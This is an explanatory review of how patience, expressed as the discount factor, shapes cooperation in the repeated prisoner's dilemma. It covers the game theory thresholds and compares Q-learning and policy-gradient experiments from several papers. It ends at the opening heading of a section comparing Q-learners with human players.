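# Patience and cooperation among learning agents in iterated social dilemmas

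## Repeated games, discounting and learning agents

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. Fishing fleets that empty a shared sea are a standard example. The smallest case, with two players and two actions, is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times and found that the pair often cooperated, although each would have scored more in any single round by defecting. The mathematician John Nash responded that rational play in the repeated game can differ from rational play in one round.

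Game theorists found that cooperation can be rational for players who expect to meet again and who care enough about what happens then. More recently, researchers have studied repeated games with learning programs as the players. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. The discount factor γ, which the designer usually fixes before training, determines how heavily later rewards count. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient in the sense that the theory requires, but only experiments can settle whether it learns to cooperate.

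### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used the payoffs below in a laboratory experiment with students, and *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) later used them with learning algorithms. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

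| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | R, R | 12, 50 |
| Player 1 defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

The experimenters set R, the reward for mutual cooperation, at 32, 40 or 48. A player gains 50 − R by defecting against a cooperator and 13 by defecting against a defector (25 instead of 12). Defection therefore earns more points in a single round whatever the co-player does, but if both players defect, they get 25 each instead of R. Most of what follows depends on the temptation to defect, 50 − R, and the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − 25. These are 18 and 7 points a round at R = 32, 10 and 15 at R = 40, and 2 and 23 at R = 48.

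R must also exceed 31, the average of 50 and 12, or the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) gives the general condition that twice the reward for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the two unequal payoffs.

Repetition changes the players' incentives only if nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round there is no future to protect, so both players defect. The round before it then has nothing riding on it either, and the argument runs all the way back to the first round. The theory therefore deals with games that go on for ever, or that may stop after any round. A strategy in such a game is a complete rule for what to do after every possible past, but the ones that matter most in the experiments look back only one round:

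| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the co-player defected | After only this player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

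Under grim trigger, a single defection by either player ends cooperation permanently, because each round of defection triggers the next. Under win-stay, lose-shift, which many papers call Pavlov, players cooperate whenever their last moves matched, even if both defected. Two players using it therefore return to cooperation after an accidental defection and one round of mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues point out that pairs playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger cannot recover from such an accident.

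### Patience as a number

An agent with discount factor γ values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward one round away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two rounds away counts γ² times as much. A reward of r in every round forever has a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0, the agent considers only the current round.

There is a second way to read γ, as a probability. Suppose that the players do not discount at all, but that after every round the game continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The round that lies t rounds ahead then takes place with probability γᵗ, and the expected total is the same sum as before. Laboratories rely on this, because no experimenter can keep students playing for ever. Dal Bó and Fréchette had a computer draw a random number after each round, with a continuation probability of 1/2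 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. For players who are neutral towards risk, Kasberger and colleagues note, the two readings are strategically equivalent. A learning algorithm needs no such device: γ stands in its update formula, and the game can simply carry on. (Economists usually write δ for the same quantity.)

A game that continues with probability γ has an expected length of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 2 rounds at γ = 0.5, 4 at 0.75, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. In the students' games, the actual averages were 1.96 rounds at γ = 1/2 and 4.42 at 3/4. The same expression gives a rough planning horizon for an agent that discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 rounds away has about 36 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and later rewards have steadily less. When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the horizon. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99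 makes the horizon ten times longer.

The horizon is measured in steps, and what counts as a step depends on the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a step is a full round with a payoff. In a sequential social dilemma, where cooperation and defection are whole courses of behaviour, a step may be a single move on a grid. The same γ can therefore make an agent patient in one game and rather short-sighted in the other.

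### Two thresholds for cooperation

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For repeated games, theorists usually require a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes empty threats. Each strategy must be a best reply after every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if both players kept to their strategies. In games with discounting, this can be tested by checking whether a player could gain by departing from the strategy once and then returning to it. If a player can't gain from a single departure after any history, they can't gain from a series of departures either.

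Take grim trigger first. A player who complies gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 50 once and then 25 for ever, worth 50 + 25γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ), compliance is at least as good when

R ≥ 50(1 − γ) + 25γ, which rearranges to γ ≥ (50 − R)/25.

For R = 32, 40 and 48, the threshold is 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08, the values that Dal Bó and Fréchette report. The punishment is also credible, because once both players are defecting, a player who cooperates alone earns 12 instead of 25 and does not change later play. The threshold does not depend on the payoff of 12.

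Now win-stay, lose-shift. Both players have been cooperating and one of them defects once, for 50. Their moves no longer match, so in the next round both defect and get 25. Those moves do match, so in the round after that both cooperate again. From there on the game is exactly where it would have been without the defection, and only the first two rounds need comparing:

R + γR ≥ 50 + 25γ, which rearranges to γ ≥ (50 − R)/(R − 25).

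At R = 40 the threshold is 10/15, or 0.67. At R = 48 it is 2/23, or 0.09, just above the threshold for grim trigger. At R = 32 it is 18/7, or about 2.6, which no discount factor can reach because discount factors do not exceed 1.

The reason is that the punishment lasts a single round. The defector loses R − 25 points, and even a fully patient player counts that loss only once. When R is below 37.5, the temptation is bigger than this loss, so one round of punishment fails at every γ. Under grim trigger, the loss recurs in each later round, and a patient player adds up the losses from all of those rounds. Fixed punishments of intermediate length fall in between. At R = 32, the loss from two rounds of mutual defection is at most 14 points, less than the temptation of 18. Three rounds bring the loss up to as much as 21, which is enough once γ reaches about 0.925.

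Kasberger and colleagues state in passing that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at R = 32 and γ = 0.95. Under their own payoffs it is not, because a player who defects gains 18 immediately and loses only 7 in the next round, discounted to 6.65. The error does not affect their data, but it does affect the interpretation. Learners who end up defecting in that game have not missed a win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium, because none exists.

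Tit-for-tat, the best known of these strategies, fails the formal test for a different reason. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and the original defector collects 50, 12, 50, 12 and so on. To deter the defection, that sequence must be worth no more than R for ever. But the player whose turn it is to retaliate faces the same sequence, starting with 50, and will retaliate only if it is worth at least as much as R for ever. Both conditions hold only when the two values are equal, at γ = (50 − R)/(R − 12). Even so, tit-for-tat was the cooperative strategy that Dal Bó and Fréchette identified most often among their students.

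### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

The general result behind these calculations is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. James Friedman proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria in 1971. In the present game, a player can secure 25 a round by defecting throughout. Roughly, for any pattern of moves that gives each player more than this on average, there is a discount factor below 1 above which players can sustain the pattern in equilibrium. The proof generalises grim trigger. Both players follow the pattern, and if either departs from it, both defect for ever. A player who departs gains once but loses in every later round, and for γ close enough to 1 the total loss is larger than the gain.

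The theorem also covers many outcomes other than mutual cooperation. If R = 40 and player 1 defects only in every third round while player 2 always cooperates, player 1 averages 43.3 and player 2 averages 30.7. Both averages exceed 25, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this unequal arrangement too, which player 2 accepts because the alternative is worse.

The worst outcome, in which both players always defect, is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every γ. If the co-player always defects, a player who cooperates loses 13 points a round and gains nothing later, however patient that player is. Raising γ adds cooperative equilibria but never removes this one. The large number of equilibria is an old complaint about the theory. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, two of its main contributors, who called it "somewhat disappointing" because it does not make sharp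 predictions.

### How risky it is to cooperate

With several equilibria available, a player's best choice depends on what the co-player will do, and a player who guesses wrong pays for it. Economists measure this risk with a simplified choice. Suppose a player considers only grim trigger and always defect, and believes that the co-player uses grim trigger with probability p and always defect otherwise. If the co-player turns out to be a defector, having chosen grim trigger costs 13 points, once, in the first round. If the co-player also uses grim trigger, the choice brings more than defecting would have, by an amount

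G = (R − 50 + 25γ)/(1 − γ).

The two options are equally good when pG = 13(1 − p), which gives p = 13/(13 + G). A player whose belief p is below that value should defect. Kasberger and colleagues define the basin of attraction of always defect as this critical probability, so a large basin means that a player must be very confident in the co-player before cooperation is worth trying. When the basin is smaller than one half, cooperation is the better choice even against a co-player who is equally likely to choose either option, and economists call it risk dominant.

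Dal Bó and Fréchette give the basins for γ = 0.5 and 0.75; the formula supplies the other two columns.

| R | Lowest γ for grim trigger | Lowest γ for win-stay, lose-shift | Lowest γ for risk dominance | Basin at γ = 0.5 | Basin at γ = 0.75 | Basin at γ = 0.9 | Basin at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | none | 0.82 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
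| 48 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At R = 32 and γ = 0.75, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player needs to be 81 per cent sure that the co-player will cooperate before attempting it. The payoff of 12 does not enter the equilibrium thresholds, but it affects this figure because a player receives it when cooperating with a defector. The size of defection's basin of attraction also depends on more than how far γ lies above the grim trigger threshold. The margin is 0.42 at R = 48 and γ = 0.5, and 0.35 at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, yet the basin is larger in the first game.

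Patience shrinks the basin, since G grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Roger Myerson observed this in 1991, using tit-for-tat as the cooperative strategy, and Dal Bó and Fréchette read this as suggesting that evolution would lead very patient players to cooperate. This is about the strongest theoretical case for expecting patience alone to produce cooperation. The case is incomplete because the basin stays above zero at every γ below 1, and a player who has only ever met defectors has no grounds for even a 3 per cent belief in a cooperator.

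People behave roughly as the measure predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students each play between 23 and 77 repeated games with changing partners. They compared first-round cooperation in games that began in the first ten rounds of the session with first-round cooperation in games that began in rounds 111 to 120. In the one treatment where mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium (R = 32, γ = 0.5), the rate fell from 29 to 5.5 per cent. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate also fell, from 31 to 22 per cent. The rate rose only where cooperation was risk dominant, from 47 to 71 per cent, and even there it declined in three of nine sessions. So experienced people who know they are playing against someone often fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium when one exists.

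### Q-learning and policy gradients

The learning programs in most of these experiments belong to two families. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action. If it remembers only the last round, there are four situations (the four possible outcomes of that round) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's running estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each round it revises the one entry it has just used:

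new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one round's experience changes the estimate; Kasberger and colleagues use a baseline of 0.15. The discount factor γ represents the agent's patience and multiplies the value of the situation the agent reaches next. The reward and γ together form the encoded preference, which is what the agent is trained to maximise and may differ from what the designer intended.

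The thresholds derived earlier reappear in the table. Suppose R = 40 and the co-player always uses grim trigger. After a round of mutual cooperation, the correct entries at γ = 0.95 are 800 for cooperating (40/0.05) and 525 for defecting (50 now, plus 0.95 times the 500 that permanent defection is worth). At γ = 0.3 they are 57.1 and 60.7, so defecting is better. Cooperating has the higher entry only when γ is above 0.40, which is the grim trigger threshold.

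An agent that always took the action with the higher entry might never find out that the other one was better. So with some probability it explores by picking an action at random, and this probability usually falls during training. In a social dilemma, some of these random moves are defections. Against a grim trigger player in an unbroken game, a single defection ends cooperation for good, and the agent then has little chance to discover that continued cooperation was worth 800.

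Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without a table of values. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy that depends only on the previous round can consist of five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agent plays a batch of games, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and changes the five probabilities slightly so that actions with higher totals than usual become more likely. In more complex games, a neural network replaces the five probabilities, or the Q-learner's table, and takes an image or a long history as input.

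In their basic form, both methods produce independent learners, which treat the co-player as part of the environment. The standard guarantee that Q-learning finds the correct values requires the environment's rules to stay fixed. A co-player that is also learning breaks this condition, because each change in one agent's behaviour changes the correct values for the other.

### An incentive to cooperate and learning to cooperate

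The threshold calculations describe a player who knows the co-player's strategy and compares two futures, but a learner has only the rewards it has received so far. If two Q-learners have drifted into mutual defection and one tries cooperating, it gets 12 instead of 25, and unless the co-player happens to respond well in later rounds, the update counts against cooperation. To escape mutual defection, the agents must both happen to cooperate at about the same time, often enough to learn that cooperation is valuable, and then also learn to respond to defection in a way that protects it. A high γ makes that outcome valuable if they reach it, but doesn't give them the experience they need to reach it.

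Learning agents can also cooperate when they have no incentive to. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, ran pairs of Q-learners with no memory of past play in a prisoner's dilemma, 100 times for each of several payoff settings. Without memory, an agent cannot reward or punish the other's past actions, so defecting is always the better action. The agents settled on mutual defection only when the gains from joint cooperation were small. When the gains were large, they cycled in and out of cooperation and spent a large fraction of the time cooperating. Two learners may therefore cooperate without being deterred by the threat of retaliation, and finding out whether they are deterred requires looking at what they do after a defection.

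This complicates a conclusion that Kasberger and colleagues draw from their Q-learners, that a cooperative equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation. The claim that it is not sufficient has good support, because their agents fail to cooperate in several games where grim trigger is an equilibrium. The claim that it is necessary rests on the only one of their twelve games with no such equilibrium. The memoryless learners are a counterexample to that claim as a general rule, as Kasberger and colleagues more or less concede in a footnote in *Algorithmic Cooperation*.

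A Q-learner trained by self-play, against a copy of itself, can settle on more than one strategy. Bertrand and colleagues list both always defect and win-stay, lose-shift among the fixed points, which are sets of table entries that the update leaves unchanged. The payoffs and γ make cooperation better for a patient agent, but which of these two fixed points it reaches also depends on the initial values in its table and on how much it explores.

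## Two Q-learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

The simplest way to test a learner is to pair it with a co-player that does not learn. The co-player's strategy is then a fixed part of the environment, so the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning holds and the learner only has to find the best reply.

### One learner against tit-for-tat

Suppose the co-player uses tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A learner that always cooperates gets 3 a round, while one that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. A learner that alternates, starting with defection, gets 5 and 0 in turn because tit-for-tat retaliates after each defection. Always defecting gives the highest discounted total when γ is below 1/4, alternating does when γ is between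 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperating does when γ is above 2/3.

So a patient learner should end up cooperating, but it has no reason to learn tit-for-tat itself. Its co-player never defects first, so the learner never needs to retaliate. Instead, it learns to cooperate whatever happens, which means other players can exploit it.

Barnett and Burden (2022), in *Oases of Cooperation*, ran this experiment with the payoffs above, using both a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. They trained agents in 100-round games at many combinations of learning rate and γ, and let the agents see the whole history of the game. Afterwards they showed each agent randomly generated histories and measured how often it chose the move that tit-for-tat would make. On this measure tit-for-tat scores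 1, while always cooperating, always defecting and moving at random all score about 0.5.

Agents trained against tit-for-tat showed no correlation with it at any setting. They always cooperated in some regions of the grid and always defected in others. Barnett and Burden suggest that an agent slow to learn how to respond to tit-for-tat faces a lot of retaliation and learns to defect to limit its losses.

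Barnett and Burden then changed the co-player to one that plays tit-for-tat up to a random round and defects from there on, so that an agent that always cooperates scores poorly. The best agents matched tit-for-tat on up to 85 per cent of histories. For the deep Q-networks, success depended mainly on the learning rate, and agents with rates outside a middle band mostly learned to defect. For PPO, the closest match came at a learning rate of 0.0001 and γ = 0.96, but the agent at the adjacent setting, 0.0003 and 0.95, learned nothing resembling tit-for-tat. They don't mention repeating any setting, so some of these contrasts may be due to chance.

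### Two learners at once

The standard guarantee no longer holds with two learners, because each faces a co-player whose behaviour keeps changing. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using Q-tables and very small recurrent neural networks. Barnett and Burden recount that reliable cooperation was hard to get in this early work, particularly from the networks.

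Barnett and Burden's own pairs did little better. The deep Q-networks learned to defect at nearly every setting, and the PPO agents defected most of the time. In play, the deep Q-networks look like tit-for-tat players, because each repeats the other's last move, which is always a defection. Barnett and Burden had to test them on randomly generated histories to see that they would have defected against a cooperator as well.

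Theory predicts mutual defection in games of exactly 100 rounds. Barnett and Burden therefore let the games end at a random round between 1 and 100, and found no improvement. They regard cooperation as a possible equilibrium of this version, but round 100 is still the last possible round. An agent that sees the whole history can tell when it has reached that round, so backward induction still applies.

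Cooperation did appear in some settings where the agents saw fewer past rounds, which also stopped them from counting rounds. PPO agents that saw only the previous round learned to cooperate with each other at a learning rate of one in a million and γ = 0.9. At ten times that learning rate and the same γ, one agent learned tit-for-tat, the other learned to defect, and the pair mostly defected. Deep Q-networks that saw five rounds became moderately cooperative around γ = 0.8. These cooperative settings are the "oases" of the title. Both values of γ are well above 0.5, the grim trigger threshold for these payoffs, but this patience did not keep the PPO pair with the higher learning rate from mostly defecting.

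The payoffs may have made the task harder than necessary. Win-stay, lose-shift, the cooperative strategy that recovers best from accidents, is an equilibrium only if γ exceeds the temptation divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. Here that ratio was 2/2, so the strategy was not an equilibrium for these agents at any γ below 1.

Barnett and Burden also trained each agent against a fixed co-player before pairing them. Deep Q-networks that had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat fell into mutual defection almost immediately once paired. PPO agents trained first against the co-player that eventually defects ended up cooperating on about 90 per cent of the test histories. But by then they had lost most of their resemblance to tit-for-tat, so a defector could have exploited them.

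### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

The most exact account of how Q-learners can leave mutual defection is in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The agents remember one round, and both use and update the same table. Under these conditions, only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are fixed points among symmetric strategies. Tit-for-tat is not one, because the best reply to it is something else, as the single learner's problem showed. Win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point if exploration is rare and γ exceeds the threshold derived earlier. (A later line of the paper prints a larger numerator in that threshold. It must be a slip, since no discount factor could satisfy it.)

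The proof follows the table through three phases. The students' game with R = 48 serves as an illustration, at γ = 0.6, the value that Bertrand and colleagues used in their simulations. Permanent mutual defection is worth 62.5 (25/0.4) and permanent mutual cooperation 120 (48/0.4). Suppose that there is no exploration, that both players have just defected, and that defecting has the higher entry in every situation:

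| Situation | Initial entry for cooperating | Initial entry for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After both defected | 75 | 90 |
| After both cooperated | 100 | 110 |

1. Both players defect, and the entry for defecting after mutual defection falls from 90 towards its true value of 62.5. When it drops below 75, cooperating has the higher entry.
2. Both players now cooperate after mutual defection, but after mutual cooperation the table still favours defecting, so they alternate between the two. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 110 towards 84, the value of alternating in this way. When it drops below 100, cooperating has the higher entry there too.
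3. Both players cooperate in every round, and the entry for doing so rises from 100 towards 120. They have reached win-stay, lose-shift and stay there.

The outcome depends on the initial values, which are "optimistic" in the sense that the entries for cooperating start above the actual return from mutual defection. In the first two phases, experience lowers the entry for defecting, while the entry for cooperating in the same situation keeps its high initial value until the agents try it. In this example, the theorem requires the entry for cooperating after mutual defection to start between 62.5 and 84, and the one after mutual cooperation between 84 and 120. In the simulations where Bertrand and colleagues broke one of their conditions, the agents did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

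Patience makes the first requirement harder to meet. At γ = 0.95, permanent mutual defection is worth 500, so an initial Q-value of 75 would keep the agents defecting forever. A designer who raises γ without raising the initial values may leave the agents unable to stop defecting, even though cooperation has become more valuable.

The shared table also matters because it makes the two copies switch to cooperation in the same round, so neither ever gets the 12 points of a lone cooperator. As long as they don't explore, they also never make different moves, so they never use the part of win-stay, lose-shift that punishes a defection. That part is left over from the initial table.

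### Exploration, step size and separate tables

The proof gives a weaker result when the agents explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with high probability, in a number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate. "Cooperative" here includes lose-shift, under which the players cooperate only every other round.

Bertrand and colleagues checked this with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, starting from optimistic initial values. They set the only payoff parameter, the incentive to cooperate g, to 1.8. The temptation to defect is then 0.2 and the loss from a round of mutual defection is 1.6, so win-stay, lose-shift needs only γ > 0.125, and γ = 0.6 is far above that. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were small, and it never occurred at an exploration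 rate of 0.2. They attribute this failure to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being a fixed point at that rate, but by their own formula it remains one up to about 0.25. The random moves therefore probably disrupt learning before they destroy the equilibrium.

They also trained a deep Q-network. A designer can't set such a network's initial values directly, so they first trained it for 500 iterations against a co-player that moved at random. Such a co-player cooperates half the time, so the network learns that defecting is best but also learns values well above those of mutual defection. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 1/2 to 0.01. It reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations, though by a different route. It began to cooperate after mismatched moves, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and only at the end learned to defect after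 a mismatch. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires different initial values after mutual defection and after mutual cooperation, and against a random co-player the previous round makes no difference to the values. In one respect the network gives better evidence than the proof, since its retaliation appeared during training.

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which agents without a shared Q-table still cooperated most of the time but kept switching strategies. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied separate learners more systematically. His learners remembered one round and explored at a constant rate. He counted a pair of strategies as cooperative if it returned from mutual defection to cooperation and never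 let one player exploit the other repeatedly.

Schaefer looked for a formula that predicts which games produce such strategies. He borrowed one from evolutionary game theory, where a population drifts towards either grim trigger or always defect, and compared the strength of the two pulls. Cooperative strategies began to appear when the ratio of the pull towards cooperation to the pull towards defection reached

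γ/(1 − γ) × K × ε,

where ε is the exploration rate and K is a correction that he estimated from the simulations for each learning rate. The formula is a fit to data, as he says himself, with no derivation from Q-learning behind it.

Here a higher γ raises both the ratio and the value that the ratio has to reach. For patient agents, the ratio rises faster than the required value. When γ is close to 1, halving 1 − γ multiplies the ratio by about eight and the required value by only about two.

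Schaefer's boundary was in the same place whether the initial values were optimistic or pessimistic, which seems to contradict Bertrand and colleagues. A likely reason is that agents exploring at a constant rate keep revising every entry in their tables, so in a long enough run the initial values stop affecting the agents' behavior.

### Grim trigger becomes fragile

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a strategy as stable if learners return to it after a small disturbance in their Q-tables. They use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the co-player b. Grim trigger can be stable if γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift can be stable if γ > c/(b − c). These are the equilibrium thresholds from the previous section in different notation, so learning does not change the minimum patience each strategy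 needs.

Geng and colleagues find that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. It differs from win-stay, lose-shift only after mutual defection, when grim trigger defects and win-stay, lose-shift cooperates. In the paper's simulations, b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.999 and the exploration rate falls to 0.01, so a co-player that means to defect cooperates by accident about once in 200 rounds. An agent that cooperates in the same round restores cooperation, which at this γ is worth about 660 points more than continued defection. A 1 in 200 chance of that is worth about 3.3 points, while cooperating loses the agent only 1 point. The agent therefore learns to cooperate after mutual defection, which turns grim trigger into win-stay, lose-shift. At γ = 0.9 the same chance is worth only 0.17 points, so grim trigger survives. When exploration is frequent, restored cooperation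 breaks down too soon to make up for the lost point.

So high patience undermines the strategy that the folk theorem's proof relies on and replaces it with win-stay, lose-shift, which is more forgiving. This helps cooperation as long as win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, which in the donation game requires b > 2c.

### Sampling noise as a way out of defection

Always defect is also stable, but Geng and colleagues' agents left it. They started with tables that favoured defection in every situation and, on average over 100 runs, moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. Their agents collect a batch of experience before each update, and the average over a small batch can differ a lot from the true average. A few lucky rounds of joint cooperation may be enough to change which action has the higher entry in the table. As the batch size grows, the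 fluctuations shrink in proportion to the inverse of its square root, and the rate of escape from defection falls exponentially.

They tested batch size directly in a different game, the stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Agents that started in defection moved to cooperation sooner with smaller batches. The experiment on the repeated donation game used only one batch size, 64, and an exploration rate that started at 1, so the agents began by playing at random. Bertrand and colleagues gave their network optimistic values in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agents escaped defection because of the batch size or because of the initial random play.

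The two accounts also differ on the learning rate. In Bertrand and colleagues' account, a small one is better, because the initial values already lead to cooperation and noise can only disrupt this. In Geng and colleagues' stag hunt formula, agents that start in a stable state of defection need noise to escape it, so a larger learning rate gets them out faster.

Geng and colleagues also tested agents that learn which strategy to use instead of which move to make. Each agent in a population chose among 100 strategies that respond to the co-player's last move. The population moved from almost always defecting to something close to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, near-unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, with cooperation staying close to 100 per cent.

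### Cooperation that comes from too little exploration

Learners can also cooperate in a game that gives them no reason to, as the memoryless agents of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* did. Geng and colleagues work out when this happens in the one-round donation game, where defecting is always better. Two Q-learners that start with sufficiently optimistic values end up with equal entries for cooperating and defecting, and keep switching between the two, if

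ε < 1 − √(c/b).

For b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is an exploration rate of about 0.29. At a rate of 0.01, their formula implies that cooperating is the preferred action more than 99 per cent of the time.

The cause is that each agent rarely tries defecting while both cooperate, so its Q-value for defecting is rarely updated and becomes outdated. When that Q-value does exceed the one for cooperating, both agents defect, their payoffs drop, and it soon falls back below. Neither agent defects alone often enough to learn that doing so earns a higher payoff. With more exploration, they learn this and defect.

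The discount factor does not appear in the condition, so a high rate of cooperation between two Q-learners is not by itself evidence that patience sustains it. To test whether the cooperation rests on an equilibrium, an experimenter can look at how the agents respond to a defection and can also raise the exploration rate. Cooperation that rests on an equilibrium should persist at an exploration rate high enough to eliminate cooperation that does not.

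### Learners with reputations

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same co-player twice, so retaliation has to come from others who know what the agent did. Geng and colleagues give each agent a good or bad reputation, which a co-player can see with probability q. Under the simplest rule, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one. Cooperating only with agents who have a good reputation is then stable if γq > c/b. When b = 5 and c = 1, for example, γ must be above 0.4 if reputations are visible half the time, compared with 0.2 if they are always visible. If q is below c/b, this strategy is not stable however patient the agents are.

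In their simulation, 100 agents with q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999 learned to cooperate with agents in good standing. They had to learn only this half of the strategy, because defection against agents in bad standing was built in.

In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. They varied γ and the learning rate across their full ranges. Cooperation rose with γ and fell with the learning rate, and it emerged only when γ was large and the learning rate small. The researchers suggest that a high learning rate overwrites past experience, so agents settle too early on whatever gives an immediate reward.

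This result cannot be credited to patience alone. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the reward in the update formula mixes the agent's own payoff with the average payoff of its neighbours, and the neighbours' share grows with the reputation of the neighbourhood. Where everyone has a perfect reputation, an agent's own payoff no longer counts. The reward then favours cooperation directly, and γ affects how agents value a reward that is no longer selfish. Zhao and colleagues also ran the comparison at a temptation of 0.42, at the edge of the range in which their population could reach full cooperation, where small changes in any setting are likely to have large effects.

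Pairs of learners without reputations show a similar pattern. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a map of cooperation between two Q-learners across values of γ and the learning rate. Agents that learned slowly and valued the future cooperated at a high level, which they sustained with win-stay, lose-shift. Short-sighted agents that learned slowly also cooperated, but at a low level.

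### What a change in γ can show

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rise in cooperation when the same algorithm is trained at γ = 0.6 instead of γ = 0.4 does not establish that the way the algorithm handles patience caused the rise. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium at γ = 0.5, and cooperation becomes risk dominant at γ = 0.6. At γ = 0.4, no strategy could sustain mutual cooperation between selfish players, so even a perfect learner would defect. The rise may only reflect the game's threshold, and any competent algorithm would produce it.

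The second threshold also matters because noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another has higher payoffs (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). An algorithm might therefore show no change at 0.5 and a large change at 0.6, and this difference would also be largely due to the payoffs.

The thresholds differ a good deal between the experiments with two players:

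| Experiment | Lowest γ for grim trigger | Lowest γ for win-stay, lose-shift | γ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Burden | 0.50 | none below 1 | varied |
| Bertrand and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Geng and colleagues, repeated donation game | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| Map in Zheng and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.20 | varied |

The two studies in which agents cooperated most reliably each used a game with a low threshold and a single γ far above it. They show that patient Q-learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift, but not how cooperation changes with patience. Barnett and Burden varied γ and found mostly defection, but win-stay, lose-shift was never an equilibrium in their game. The contrast between "provably collude" and "oases" may be due as much to the payoffs as to the learning algorithms.

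A better test would change γ and the payoffs together, so that the incentive to cooperate stays about the same. In the students' game, for example, defection's basin of attraction is 0.06 at R = 48 and γ = 0.9, and 0.05 at R = 40 and γ = 0.95. Both cooperative strategies are equilibria in both cases. If a learner cooperated much more in one of these games than in the other, the basin could not explain the difference, and a more plausible cause would be how γ affects the algorithm's learning.

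## Q-learners and people in the same twelve games

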